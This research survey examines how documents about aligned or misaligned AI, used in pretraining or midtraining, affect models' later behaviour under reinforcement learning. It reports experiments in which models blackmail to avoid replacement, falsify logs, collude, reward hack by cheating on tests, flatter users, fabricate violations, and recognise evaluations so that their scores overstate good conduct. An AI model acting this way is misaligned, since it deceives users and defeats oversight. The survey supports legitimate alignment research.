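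On the two-option questions, as expected, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the aligned action most often, and the model trained on documents about misaligned AI chose it least often. All three models chose it much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models did, and the gaps among the three were smaller. The gap was smaller still on questions that had no matching documents.

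The chat tests resembled the documents less, and the order mostly disappeared on them. Models trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as those trained on documents about misaligned AI on all but two tests. The aligned documents produced better behavior in a scenario that gives the model a reason to blackmail a person who threatens to replace it, and the misaligned documents produced better answers to a set of difficult questions about human well-being.

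One chat test bears directly on manipulation. The researchers took real, anonymized ChatGPT conversations that tended to elicit deception and had each model write the next reply. Another model read the reasoning behind each reply and looked for signs of deception. Models trained on the aligned and misaligned documents had similar scores. These results are better evidence of how a chatbot would treat its users than the two-option questions, because the conversations came from actual use. The blackmail scenario is less relevant to manipulation because a blackmailer exploits a weakness but makes the threat openly.

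In the agent tests, the models could secretly break rules, underperform on purpose, or cheat on programming problems that had no honest solution. The model trained on text about aligned AI did best on tests of falsifying logs and colluding with another agent, but worst on one that involved checking a long document. The three models' average results across all the agent tests did not differ significantly.

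### What changed as the reasoning training continued

The reward in this training only checked answers, so the formula predicts no consistent change in how often the models deceive or blackmail people. OpenAI nevertheless found that behavior on every chat test except blackmail improved during reinforcement learning. The improvement was larger than any difference between models trained on different documents.

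One possible explanation is that a model that reasons better is better at working out what a conversation calls for. Such a model may also recognize more often that it is being tested, and OpenAI raises the possibility that the documents made models more aware of evaluations. If so, the scores would overstate how well the models behave with ordinary users. None of these explanations involves a reward for good conduct, so the result is hard to reconcile with the view that behavior changes only because of what is rewarded.

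On the two-option questions, the scores of the ordinary model and the model trained on documents about aligned AI stayed level or fell slightly during later training. The score of the model trained on documents about misaligned AI rose and then fell. OpenAI says the harm from the misaligned documents tends to disappear with reasoning training, but that was only partly true on these questions, since the models still came out in the expected order. A steady loss of the bad prior would not make the score rise before falling, though with one run for each set of documents, the curve could also be noise.

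### Why both kinds of document seemed to help

On every chat test, the models trained on either set of documents did at least as well as the model trained on neither, and they did substantially better on blackmail and on the questions about well-being. The persona selection model would suggest that stories about AI systems push the assistant toward the kind of character they depict. It does not obviously explain why stories about both good and bad AI systems should help.

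OpenAI proposes that documents of either kind may make alignment failures more salient to the model, so that it learns good behavior from fewer examples during reinforcement learning. A story about an AI that lies also describes the honest option and the AI's reasons for avoiding it. A model that has read thousands of such stories has practice in recognizing the choice between lying and honesty, whichever the AI chose.

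The hypothesis has a gap, since the reinforcement learning contained no examples of good behavior toward people. Any effect would have to be indirect. For example, a model might learn to check its reasoning carefully on mathematics problems and then, because it has read so much about deception, apply the same care when it is about to deceive someone.

Other evidence is mixed. The model that Tice and colleagues trained on misaligned documents throughout pretraining ended up better than their ordinary model, as expected under the salience hypothesis. But misaligned documents introduced late in training made models worse, and removing most text about AI made them better. If salience were the main influence, a model that had read little about AI should have done worse. It seems more likely that the documents both suggest how an AI behaves and draw attention to the choice. The suggestion would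 then matter most on questions that closely resemble the documents.

The comparison also doesn't control for the amount of training. The ordinary model skipped the extra stage, so it was trained on about 340 million fewer tokens, and some of the benefit might come from the additional prose, whatever its subject. Two further runs would help test this, one with documents that describe these dilemmas without saying what the AI chose and one with an equal amount of text about something else. If the salience hypothesis is right, the documents that omit the AI's choice should help about as much as the stories do, and the unrelated text should not help.

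### Documents about reward hacking

The documents in those experiments were about AI systems in general. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) used documents about the model itself. One set described a world where Claude always exploits flaws in its reward, and the other a world where it never does. The documents discussed this tendency but did not demonstrate it.

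The researchers trained several pretrained Anthropic models on one of the two sets of documents, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat. The largest model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the documents in which Claude cheats, and fell to 3.5% after training on the other set. The rate for Haiku, a smaller model, rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the cheating documents and fell to 2.9% after the others.

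Some of these tasks come close to manipulation because cheating meant misleading people. A model asked for a persuasive phone review could earn a good score by exaggerating the phone's features and playing down its faults. In another task, a model trained on the cheating documents was asked for a social media plan and reasoned that it should pursue likes and comments by any means, including manipulative tactics. Hu and colleagues also counted deceptive behavior in these tasks separately, and tested whether the model would shift its answers to political questions to suit the user's views.

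They then continued training Haiku in several ways, one of which used a nearly silent reward that depended only on whether the answer was in the right format. After this training, the model trained on text saying that Claude cheats was more deceptive, more sycophantic and more prone to reward hacking than the ordinary model. The model trained on text saying the opposite was less sycophantic and hacked less than the ordinary model, but was no less deceptive. The reward could not have caused these differences, because it was the same for all three models and did not depend on the content of the answers. At least over a short run, training with a clean reward did not remove either the good or the bad prior.

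More realistic training had a larger effect. Either supervised training on conversations with an assistant or reinforcement learning toward being helpful, honest and harmless was enough to remove the increase in deceptive behavior and in overwriting a program's tests. The exception was one version of the reinforcement learning, which left deceptive reasoning at 1.5%, compared with 0.1% for the ordinary model.

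Milder habits lasted longer, with slight increases in reward hacking remaining after every kind of training, although some were within the margin of error. Differences in political sycophancy also remained, except after supervised training on the company's usual mixture of data. Hu and colleagues think supervised training removed more because it supplies responses from outside, whereas in reinforcement learning the model practices on responses it writes itself. This explanation fits the film-quotation experiment, which showed a limit on exploration that supervised examples avoid.

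A disposition may also survive without showing in behavior. In one experiment, the researchers first gave the models supervised training in being helpful. Afterward, all the models rarely reasoned about getting a high reward. The researchers then placed them in a toy environment whose grader accepted both honest solutions and hacks. Every model began to hack more, but the model that had earlier read that Claude cheats reasoned about reward far more often than the others. An auditor who tested that model just after the supervised training would have found almost nothing unusual.

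### The same documents with clean and faulty rewards

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) changed both the documents and the reward. They trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find flaws. They hoped a model that believed this could learn to hack without becoming worse in other ways. They then trained it either on programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating, or on a version with the loopholes closed.

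The documents led the model to describe reward hacking favorably, defend this view in debates, and express approval of its own hacks. But after learning to hack, it was more misaligned than a model that had learned to hack without reading the documents. Its score on a 0-to-1 scale combining ten measures ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model. In the version without loopholes, models that had read the documents were less misaligned.

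One of the ten measures clearly involves manipulation. The model works as a trading assistant and learns that the firm will expand its role if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. It can fabricate a violation to mislead the people who decide whether to expand its role. The models trained on the documents before learning to hack scored worse on this measure and on the other nine.

The clean reward prevented most of the harm that the stories of misaligned AI could have done. The harm depended on the reward and the stories together, which neither strong explanation predicts. The result also shows that asking a model about its beliefs is a poor way to predict how later training will affect it. However, the stories slightly raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, mainly in a scenario where the model could use blackmail to prevent monitoring.

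### Blackmail and the pretraining prior

Anthropic has used a similar approach to find out why its own models misbehaved. Models in the Claude 4 family sometimes used blackmail in a fictional scenario where a company was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered two explanations. The first was that training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, through data meant to make the model either harmless or capable. The second was that safety training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned from pretraining text to expect of an AI in a dramatic story.

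Results from Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the blackmail came from the model's dispositions rather than the reward. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. A model that wasn't trained on these documents also began to behave better during the same reinforcement learning, which the researchers take as a sign that the reward was not the source of the problem.

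The argument about reward is weaker than the one about documents. The reinforcement learning used only environments chosen to make the model harmless, so the run could not show whether training for capability had encouraged blackmail. Reducing a behavior by changing the prior also does not prove that the old prior caused it, because a better character might offset a bad habit that came from a reward.

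The reinforcement learning rewarded good conduct and so supported what the model had learned from the documents. The lasting improvement is therefore not evidence about rewards that don't depend on conduct. Kutasov and colleagues say they would not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

### Why the results disagree

Tice and colleagues concluded that the effects of pretraining persist, while OpenAI found little benefit in realistic settings. The results conflict less than these conclusions suggest, because both teams found that a difference remained on questions resembling the documents, and only OpenAI also tested conversations and agents.

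The size and ability of the models probably explain part of the difference. OpenAI's model reasoned before it answered and usually chose the aligned action whichever documents it had trained on, so the documents could make less difference. The 6.9-billion-parameter models picked a letter without reasoning first and were far less capable, so they may have relied more on associations learned from the documents.

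The type of later training also differed, but it is hard to say which way this would shift the results. Hu and colleagues found that more of the documents' effect remained after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found nearly the opposite. Models trained on documents about different motives became much more alike when reinforcement learning replaced supervised examples.

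The best-supported explanation is that the effect weakens as the tests become less similar to the documents, because this also happened within each study. In Tice and colleagues' study, post-training removed most of the effect on personality tests but left much of it on the two-option questions. They also tried general fiction about kind AI systems, which affected the two-option questions much less than documents about the same dilemmas did. The effect of Anthropic's stories did carry over to blackmail, but those stories illustrated a detailed constitution that other documents explained at length, and the model was more capable.

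If distance is the explanation, the documents might never have had much effect on how OpenAI's model behaved in conversation. The reasoning training would then have had no bad disposition to remove, and much of what looks like washing out may not be. Training with a clean reward can test whether a disposition lasts, but only if the model already had that disposition in the situations the test covers.

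### Why a mathematics reward tests so little

Training that rewards correct mathematics or working code gives the model nobody to manipulate, so it never directly rewards or penalizes manipulation such as flattering a user. If manipulation becomes rarer anyway, the cause must be something like forgetting, better reasoning, or habits spreading from one kind of task to another.

A reward designed to remove the incentive to manipulate works differently. Under the path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues, for example, a chatbot would still sometimes flatter people, but it would earn nothing for how the flattery made them feel. Whether it then flattered people less would depend on what the rest of the reward favored. OpenAI's experiment included no training of this kind, so the fading effect there is not evidence about whether such a reward would work, and a lasting effect would not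 have been either.

The reward for correct formatting comes closer, because the answers it scored could be honest or deceptive, and it treated both the same. Under that reward, the model trained on text saying that Claude cheats stayed more deceptive and more sycophantic. If the wellness company's chatbot already flattered its users, it might likewise keep doing so after the company removed the extra points for flattery, and months of mathematics training would give the company no good reason to expect the flattery to stop.

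## Training data that fits two motives equally well

A better test of whether a disposition survives neutral training uses conversations in which an honest adviser and a flatterer would give the same reply. Suppose a user of the wellness chatbot correctly suspects that late coffee is keeping her awake. An honest chatbot agrees because she is right, and a flattering one because she will like hearing it, so any rating of the reply rewards both motives equally. If every training conversation is like this, the data can't determine which motive the model ends up with. The experimenter finds out by testing the model on conversations where the motives call for different replies, such as the one about the supplement.

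This design uses ambiguous training data, which fits two motives equally well. If two models that start out different train on the same ambiguous data, they have the same objective in that stage, so any difference in their test behavior must come from what they learned earlier. The log-odds formula doesn't predict the outcome, because the test conversations are new situations. "Motive" here means only the rule that best predicts the model's choices when the two rules disagree.

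So far, researchers have used the design to study tastes in cheese and the hiring of ships' crews, and a related experiment measured cheating on programming tasks. None of these experiments measured manipulation.

### Identical fine-tuning, different values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chat transcripts that expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. A model could learn from these transcripts to prefer affordable things, American things, or only certain cheeses. Before this fine-tuning, they trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to pro-American values.

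Both copies then trained on the same cheese transcripts. Afterward, the first tended to prefer cheaper items in art, transportation and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the transcripts showed these values less strongly.

That last comparison matters because a model that has read a lot of pro-American text may become more pro-American whatever cheese it learns to like. To separate the two effects, Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models and calculated

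I = [T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese)] − [T(documents, no cheese) − T(no documents, no cheese)],

where T is how strongly a model shows the value. If I is positive, the documents have a larger effect on a model that also trains on the cheese transcripts, so they have changed what it learns from them. With six models and two values, there were twelve results. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama, the model family that Li and colleagues had used, showed the effect for American values but not for affordability. The repetition was only approximate, since some of the original data and scoring code was unavailable, and it used one training run per condition where Li and colleagues had used four. Documents can evidently change what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but they don't do so reliably.

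### A dispatcher with two possible motives

Baines and colleagues built a larger test around an invented world in which AI dispatchers assign trading voyages to ships' crews. One possible motive is to follow a charter, under which a crew qualifies only if it is skilled enough, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any specialty the voyage requires. The job goes to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, and three further rules break ties. The charter has no rule about price. The other motive is profit, which means choosing the crew with the lowest total quote.

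In one training example, a voyage of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. A crew called Kest has skill 5 and charges 40 coins to mobilize, 20 per sailor per day and 65 for its specialty, or 405 in all. The other four crews have skill 2 or 3, and the cheapest of them, Uvara, costs 510. Kest is therefore both the only qualified crew and the cheapest one. The model learns to answer with only Kest's name. An experimenter could turn this into a test case by raising Kest's mobilization fee to 400. Kest would then cost 765 coins, 50% more than Uvara, which is about the average premium in the actual test. The charter would still require Kest, but a dispatcher who cared about profit would hire Uvara.

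The main experiments used GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters. One copy was midtrained on 190 million tokens, including documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. A second copy's documents described dispatchers who maximize profit, and a third copy trained on unrelated text. All three then learned to act as assistants and trained on 8,192 ambiguous assignments. In further versions, the researchers replaced 164 of these examples (2%) with assignments where the motives conflicted and the answer favored one of them. Each table cell gives the percentage of test cases in which the model chose the charter's crew, then the percentage in which it chose the cheapest crew.

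| Midtraining documents | Ambiguous examples only | 2% favor profit | 2% favor the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90, 7 | 13, 82 | 92, 5 |
| Unrelated | 37, 55 | 5, 92 | 77, 9 |
| Profit | 5, 92 | 0, 62 | 38, 46 |

In the remaining cases, the model chose another crew or gave an answer that the researchers' program couldn't read. In the cell with 0 and 62, 38% of all answers were unreadable.

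After training only on ambiguous examples, each model mostly followed the motive described in its documents. But 164 examples that favored profit cut charter-following from 90% to 13%, and the same number favoring the charter cut profit-seeking from 92% to 46%. Baines and colleagues describe both changes as reversals, but in the second case the model still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's.

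More midtraining gave little protection against conflicting examples. With about a billion tokens instead of 190 million, the charter model followed the charter in 89% of cases after ambiguous training and in 17% after the version with 2% conflicting examples. Smaller models learned the motive less well to begin with. A Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters followed the charter in 65% of cases, compared with 22% for its control, and the documents had almost no effect on a model with 4 billion.

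### Why 164 examples were enough

Two percent sounds like a trace of contamination, but the other 98% of the examples contained no information about which motive to adopt. If training works roughly like inference, the odds between the motives after training are

(odds before) × (product over all examples of P(answer | charter) / P(answer | profit)).

For an ambiguous example, the two probabilities are equal and the ratio is 1, so even thousands of such examples leave the odds unchanged. A conflicting example whose answer favors profit has a ratio below 1. If each such answer were only 5% more probable under profit than under the charter, 164 of them would shift the odds toward profit by a factor of 1.05¹⁶⁴, or about 3,000.

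The observed shift was smaller. The charter model's odds of choosing the charter's crew over the cheapest one went from about 13 to 1 in favor to about 6 to 1 against. That is an 81-fold change, or about 2.7% per example, compounded. The comparison is loose because a neural network doesn't perform this calculation and can learn something between the two motives, but it does suggest that 164 consistent examples are plenty of evidence.

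They were also the only training examples that resembled the test, in which every case was a conflict between the charter and profit. All 164 such conflicts in the training data were settled in favor of profit, so contamination among those examples was 100%.

The documents still had some effect, since the charter model followed the charter in 13% of cases, compared with 5% for the control. The effects of the documents and the conflicting examples roughly add in log-odds when the examples favor the charter, but not when they favor profit. Examples favoring the charter multiplied the odds of following it by about 13 in the control and 15 in the profit model. Examples favoring profit divided those odds by about 12 in the control but by 81 in the charter model, so the charter documents lost much of their effect instead of merely being outweighed. Each cell had only one training run, so the asymmetry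 could be partly chance. Models may also fall back on profit more easily, since they learn from ordinary text that buyers like low prices.

Baines and colleagues varied the price of the charter's crew. The charter model trained only on ambiguous examples kept choosing that crew as it grew more expensive. The one trained with 2% profit examples gave up on the charter much sooner as the price rose. Such a model would pass a test in which following the charter costs almost nothing and fail one in which it costs a lot.

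Conflicting examples did less harm in a more realistic setting. Li and colleagues trained a model on documents about its specification, fine-tuned it on conversations that followed the specification, and tested it as a company's email agent that learns it may be replaced. The combined training cut the rate of harmful actions, such as leaking proprietary data, from 68% to 5% in the open model Qwen2.5-32B. When Baines and colleagues recreated this training and reversed 2% of the conversations, the rate rose from 6% to 31%. Without the documents, it reached 65%. Here, the other 98% of the conversations demonstrated good conduct, which reinforced the documents. Even so, once 20% of the conversations were reversed, the model trained with the documents behaved as badly as the original model.

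### A charter the model endorses but doesn't apply

In conversation, the two charter models were almost indistinguishable. Baines and colleagues quizzed them on the charter's clauses, asked how they would choose a crew, and posed everyday dilemmas, such as whether to order from the supplier a fairness policy required or from a cheaper one. The model trained on 2% profit examples knew the charter as well as the other and said about as often that it would put rules before profit. But it chose the cheapest crew in 82% of actual assignments.

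An auditor who relied on interviews would therefore have approved both models. Jose and Stastny found a similar gap between models' statements about reward hacking and how later training affected those models. A chatbot's statement that it values candor is also poor evidence that it will be candid with a user who wants approval.

The documents also gave limited help with rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. In another version, every fine-tuning example followed the charter where profit would have led to a different choice. However, only five of the charter's seven clauses for choosing a crew ever determined the answer. Models with and without the charter documents learned those five almost perfectly. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly in 53% of cases with the documents and 19% without them, while Gemma 3 27B did so in 37% with them and 26% without.

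Part of this benefit came from worked examples in the documents. About half of the charter documents worked through a specific assignment, and the rest only discussed the practice. When the researchers replaced the worked examples for the two undemonstrated clauses with more discussion, the benefit shrank in both models. In a separate experiment with ambiguous fine-tuning, the 12-billion-parameter model followed the charter in 37% of cases when its documents contained no worked examples, compared with 65% for the usual mixture. So the midtraining worked partly by demonstrating the behavior, much as fine-tuning does, and less by explaining a value for the model to apply on its own.

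Fine-tuning can make a model follow a rule less often even when no training example contradicts it. Baines and colleagues also invented a programming language, Python 4, and described eight of its rules in midtraining documents. They then fine-tuned models on 1,024 examples, most of them programs that used only four of the rules. Use of the other four fell from 75% to 50% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 48% to 9% in a smaller Gemma model. If a wellness company fine-tunes a model on examples of candor about sleep and diet, the model may lose a midtrained rule about medication even if none of the examples oppose it.

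### Reinforcement learning on ambiguous assignments

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Baines and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a reward for correct assignments. For this they used a different model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and added the changes from midtraining to a version that could already reason.

After supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, this model followed the charter in 40% of test cases, compared with 20% for its control, according to the full results, although the paper's main text gives the difference as 34 points. Reinforcement learning on ambiguous assignments reduced the difference to about 8 points when the model answered without written reasoning, and both models preferred the cheapest crew. When the model reasoned first, the charter documents had a moderate effect before reinforcement learning, and this effect shrank slightly over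 256 training steps. In its reasoning, the model sometimes quoted phrases from the charter to narrow the options and then chose the cheapest crew. The researchers could not tell whether the model had forgotten some rules or was ignoring them.

The reward treated both motives alike in that the same crew was correct under either. It may still have favored profit if the model found the right crew more reliably by comparing prices than by applying the charter's ordered rules, as in the analysis of reasoning styles by Oh and colleagues. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because every example contains the right answer whichever motive the model relies on. Whether the reward favored profit in this way is untested, and Baines and colleagues did not publish how accurately the model applied each rule.

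Hu and colleagues had found the opposite pattern, and one comparison on one model can't settle which is more typical.

### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

Ambiguous data leaves the motive open because the training cases never separate the two possibilities. Training can also strengthen a bad tendency when the cases do separate them and every label is correct. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, demonstrated this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and programming problems that each came with some tests, one of them wrong. A program could pass every test only by cheating, for example by returning the wrong expected output for that particular input. The experiment had three steps:

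1. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat. It cheated 28% of the time.
2. They discarded every program that cheated, using a language model as judge and then checking many of the remaining examples by hand. This left 146 honest solutions with the reasoning that preceded them.
3. They trained the model on these examples with the instruction to pass the tests removed.

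The trained model cheated significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. A comparison model, trained on honest solutions with the instruction left in place, cheated less than it had before training. So the correct answers alone don't explain the increase, and removing the instruction changed what the model learned from them.

The likely cause is the reasoning in the training examples. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one example, it had to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, and one test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model pointed out the error, considered building a workaround and then chose the correct logic. With the instruction removed, the example taught the model to think about getting around a faulty test when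 nobody had asked it to.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could increase cheating. Suppose the model thinks about passing the tests in 10% of problems, and cheats in 40% of those and 5% of the rest. Its overall cheating rate is 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 8.5%. Training on honest solutions might cut the two rates to 30% and 4%. But if it also makes the model think about the tests in half of all problems, the overall rate rises to 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 17%. This can happen because the label affects how the model's reasoning ends, but nothing checks which reasoning the training makes more common.

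This also fits the results when Azarbal and colleagues trained other models on the same data. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot and probably already reasoned about the tests. All three still cheated more than they did after ordinary training on honest solutions. A hidden trait that passes only between copies of the same model therefore can't be the whole explanation.

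Turner sees the result as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations that lead to it. Some readers of the post argued that similar reasoning became more common because the model was trained to reproduce text containing it, which doesn't show that training strengthened the internal process behind it. Training on the programs without the reasoning would help decide between these interpretations. The researchers agreed that this would be valuable but had not done it. They are also almost certain that removed instructions are not why leading models cheat today. The experiment used supervised learning, but reinforcement learning that scores only the answer also strengthens whatever reasoning came before it.

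The same thing could happen with a chatbot in the conversation about coffee. The model might reason that agreeing will please the user and then tell her, truthfully, that coffee is probably the cause. Doctors who graded only the reply would give it the top score, and training would make that reasoning more likely. When another user asks about her supplement, the same reasoning leads the model to flatter her.

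Azarbal and others have since proposed reversing the procedure. Their method samples responses under instructions that discourage misbehavior, then trains the model on those responses as if the instructions had been more permissive. For example, a wellness company could sample replies under an instruction to be candid, then pair them with a prompt that allows flattery for training.

### Honest advice and flattery with the same rating

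User ratings have the same problem as the dispatcher's training data. In many conversations, the honest reply is also welcome, so a high rating doesn't show whether the chatbot was trying to be honest or to please the user. The two motives can be told apart only in conversations where honesty disappoints the user, which is also where users are most likely to reward flattery. These conversations might make up 2% of the data, and a company that looked at average ratings would hardly notice them.

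The same reasoning suggests that the company could fix this inexpensively by having doctors grade only the few conversations where honest and flattering replies differ. In the dispatcher experiment, 164 examples that favored the charter raised charter-following from 37% to 77% in the control and from 5% to 38% in the profit model. Finding the right conversations would be difficult, because flattery and encouragement overlap and no program can calculate where they diverge. Conflicting grades would also weaken the fix. When Baines and colleagues included examples favoring each motive, 10% of the data apiece, most of the effect of midtraining disappeared.

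A dataset to test this on manipulation could start with four kinds of conversation.

| Situation | Honest reply | Flattering reply | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user correctly blames late coffee for her bad sleep | Agrees | Agrees | Training |
| The user thinks she is failing, but her sleep diary shows progress | Corrects her and points to the progress | Does the same | Training |
| The user plans to treat two months of bad sleep with a supplement | Tells her to see a doctor | Praises her judgment | Test |
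| The user asks whether a friend's criticism of her sleep plan is fair, and it is | Says that it is | Takes her side | Test |

The second kind keeps the model from learning to always agree, since both motives require it to contradict the user in those cases. Before the shared training, one copy of the model would train on documents about candid advisers, another on documents about ingratiating ones, and a third on unrelated text. Further copies would train on the same mixture, but with 2% of the conversations replaced by ones that resemble the test cases and reward either the flattering reply or the honest one.

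The dispatcher experiments also suggest several checks. In an early version, the charter did not always determine a single crew, and models then chose the cheapest candidate, which mixed the two motives. Baines and colleagues therefore recommend simple tests, fixed in advance, of how models behave in easy cases. They also adjusted prices until the control divided its choices roughly evenly, so that a change in either direction would be visible. With flattery, the experimenter could vary how much the user seems to want approval, which would also show how much pressure the chatbot can withstand and remain candid. If the training uses reinforcement learning, the experimenter should also confirm that candid and ingratiating models earn the same average rating on the training conversations. If a slightly warmer tone earned even a fraction of a point more, the data would not fit both motives equally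 well.

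## Increasing the amount of reinforcement learning

Khursheed and colleagues taught models a constitution and then trained them with an opposing reward. Between steps 60 and 120 of that training, the models lost most of their remaining advantage over the untreated model, so stopping at step 60 would have made character training look more effective. Commercial runs are presumably much longer than 120 steps, so it matters whether a character keeps fading as reinforcement learning continues or partly lasts. To find out, researchers have to keep the starting model and the reward the same and change only the amount of training.

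### What counts as more training

The simplest measure of the amount of reinforcement learning is the number of training steps. But their effect also depends on how much more reward manipulation gets than other behavior, so a hundred steps with a strong reward for flattery can have a larger effect than a thousand steps with a weak one.

A developer can also draw more samples per prompt. GRPO compares each reply with others to the same prompt, so a group with no flattering replies provides no training signal about flattery. If 1% of replies flatter, a group of 8 contains at least one flattering reply about 8% of the time, and a group of 64 does so about 47% of the time. Larger groups therefore matter most for a model whose character keeps manipulation rare.

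Adding new kinds of environment changes the objective, because each environment has its own reward. Kutasov and colleagues started with chat environments in which users made harmful requests. They kept the requests but added more varied instructions and tools that the model never needed. With these additions, the model improved somewhat faster on tests of whether it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Variety helped good conduct spread to new situations, and it might do the same for manipulation if the environments rewarded manipulation.

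The last measure is the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) warn in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* against using it to compare training methods. Changes unrelated to the reward can produce a large divergence, and a small, targeted change can alter the model's behavior a lot. In their experiments, reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling (drawing n replies and keeping the one that scores highest) for a similar gain.

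### Fading and locking in

One forecast is that a model's starting character fades as reinforcement learning increases. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that reinforcement learning for reasoning can use as much computation as pretraining or more, on material very different from the human writing from which the model learned its characters. If the starting character does fade, a model that starts out candid and one that starts out ingratiating should become more alike, even under a reward that favors neither trait.

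The rival forecast is that the starting character locks itself in, because it determines which replies the model samples and so which ones training can reinforce. Suppose that a helpful reply earns 1 whether it is flattering or candid, and an unhelpful one earns 0. In the simplest kind of policy-gradient training, which keeps a separate score for each type of reply, the log-odds of flattery against candor change at a rate proportional to

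(π_f − π_c)(1 − R̄),

where π_f and π_c are the current probabilities of helpful replies that flatter and helpful replies that are candid, and R̄ is the average reward. If the model flatters helpfully 30% of the time and is candid and helpful 10% of the time, flattery gains ground simply because the model practices it more. In a model with the opposite habits, candor would gain. The change slows as R̄ approaches 1, when nearly every reply is helpful.

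The idealized algorithm behind the log-odds formula would leave the balance between flattery and candor unchanged here, so whether a character locks in may depend partly on the algorithm. The calculation also ignores that real networks share weights across replies. The forum post suggests that a model that understands its training could deliberately produce high-scoring replies that also express its existing motives, so that training strengthens them.

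### More training on an imperfect reward

Long before these experiments on character, researchers had studied what happens when a model trains for longer on a reward that only approximates what its developer wants. Because collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, using its choices between pairs of replies. They then trained a language model against one of these smaller models and tracked the scores it received from both the small model and the large one.

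The imitation's score kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). The true reward is back at its starting level at d = e^(a/b), about 2.7 times as far out. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to steps. If both patterns held throughout a run, one that peaked at step 1,000 would have lost all its gains by about step 2,700.

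For the wellness chatbot, the true reward might be how well users sleep six months later, and the imperfect reward might be the ratings they give. Early training would make the chatbot's advice clearer, which would improve both. Later training would add behaviors that raise only the ratings.

A larger language model gained less from this training but peaked at almost the same distance. Better reward models and more comparison data improved the true reward, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance.

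Later work extended the result. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the same formula fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far the data can support further training. In their model, the average gain in true reward is at most

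σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here K is the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true reward among possible replies, and p the share of those replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the comparisons contain too little information to support any further gain, and increasing the divergence risks exploiting errors in the reward model. More data raises the maximum gain slowly, since squaring the number of comparisons roughly doubles the logarithm but raises the maximum by only about 40%. The law fitted the experiments closely, but they used best-of-n sampling and reweighted replies, not reinforcement learning.

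These results partly support the objective-centered account, because they show that a flawed reward does more damage as training continues. They don't show that the damage is manipulation, since the true score can also fall because of padding or mistakes. They also don't test whether the model's character matters, because none of the experiments varied it.

The damage can come suddenly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. Five of them lowered the true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was abrupt as the model got larger. In one traffic simulation, the reward was average speed, but the real aim was short journeys. Small models merged their car onto the highway, while larger models stopped it on the ramp, which kept the highway moving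 but left the passengers stuck. The researchers varied the number of training steps only as a side check in the Atari game, where the true reward rose at first and then fell.

None of this involved language models or influence over people. But if long training can produce a similar switch in a chatbot, measuring the chatbot only at the start and end of training would not show when it began to manipulate users or how quickly the change happened.

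### Models that look for what earns reward

The most detailed record of how a language model's tendencies changed within one training run comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. In the OpenAI post *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined a stretch of o3's training that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. As training went on, the model more often reasoned about grading or oversight that lay outside the scenario it had been given. In alignment tests, the share of responses in which it remarked that it was probably in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

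Longer reasoning doesn't explain the whole increase, since the increase also appeared in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length. More reasoning about reward also didn't always come with more misaligned actions. In one test, the model answers a survey privately and then has to give a safety board a copy of its answers, which it could falsify to look less interested in power. Over the run, the model reasoned about reward and oversight more and more, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began.

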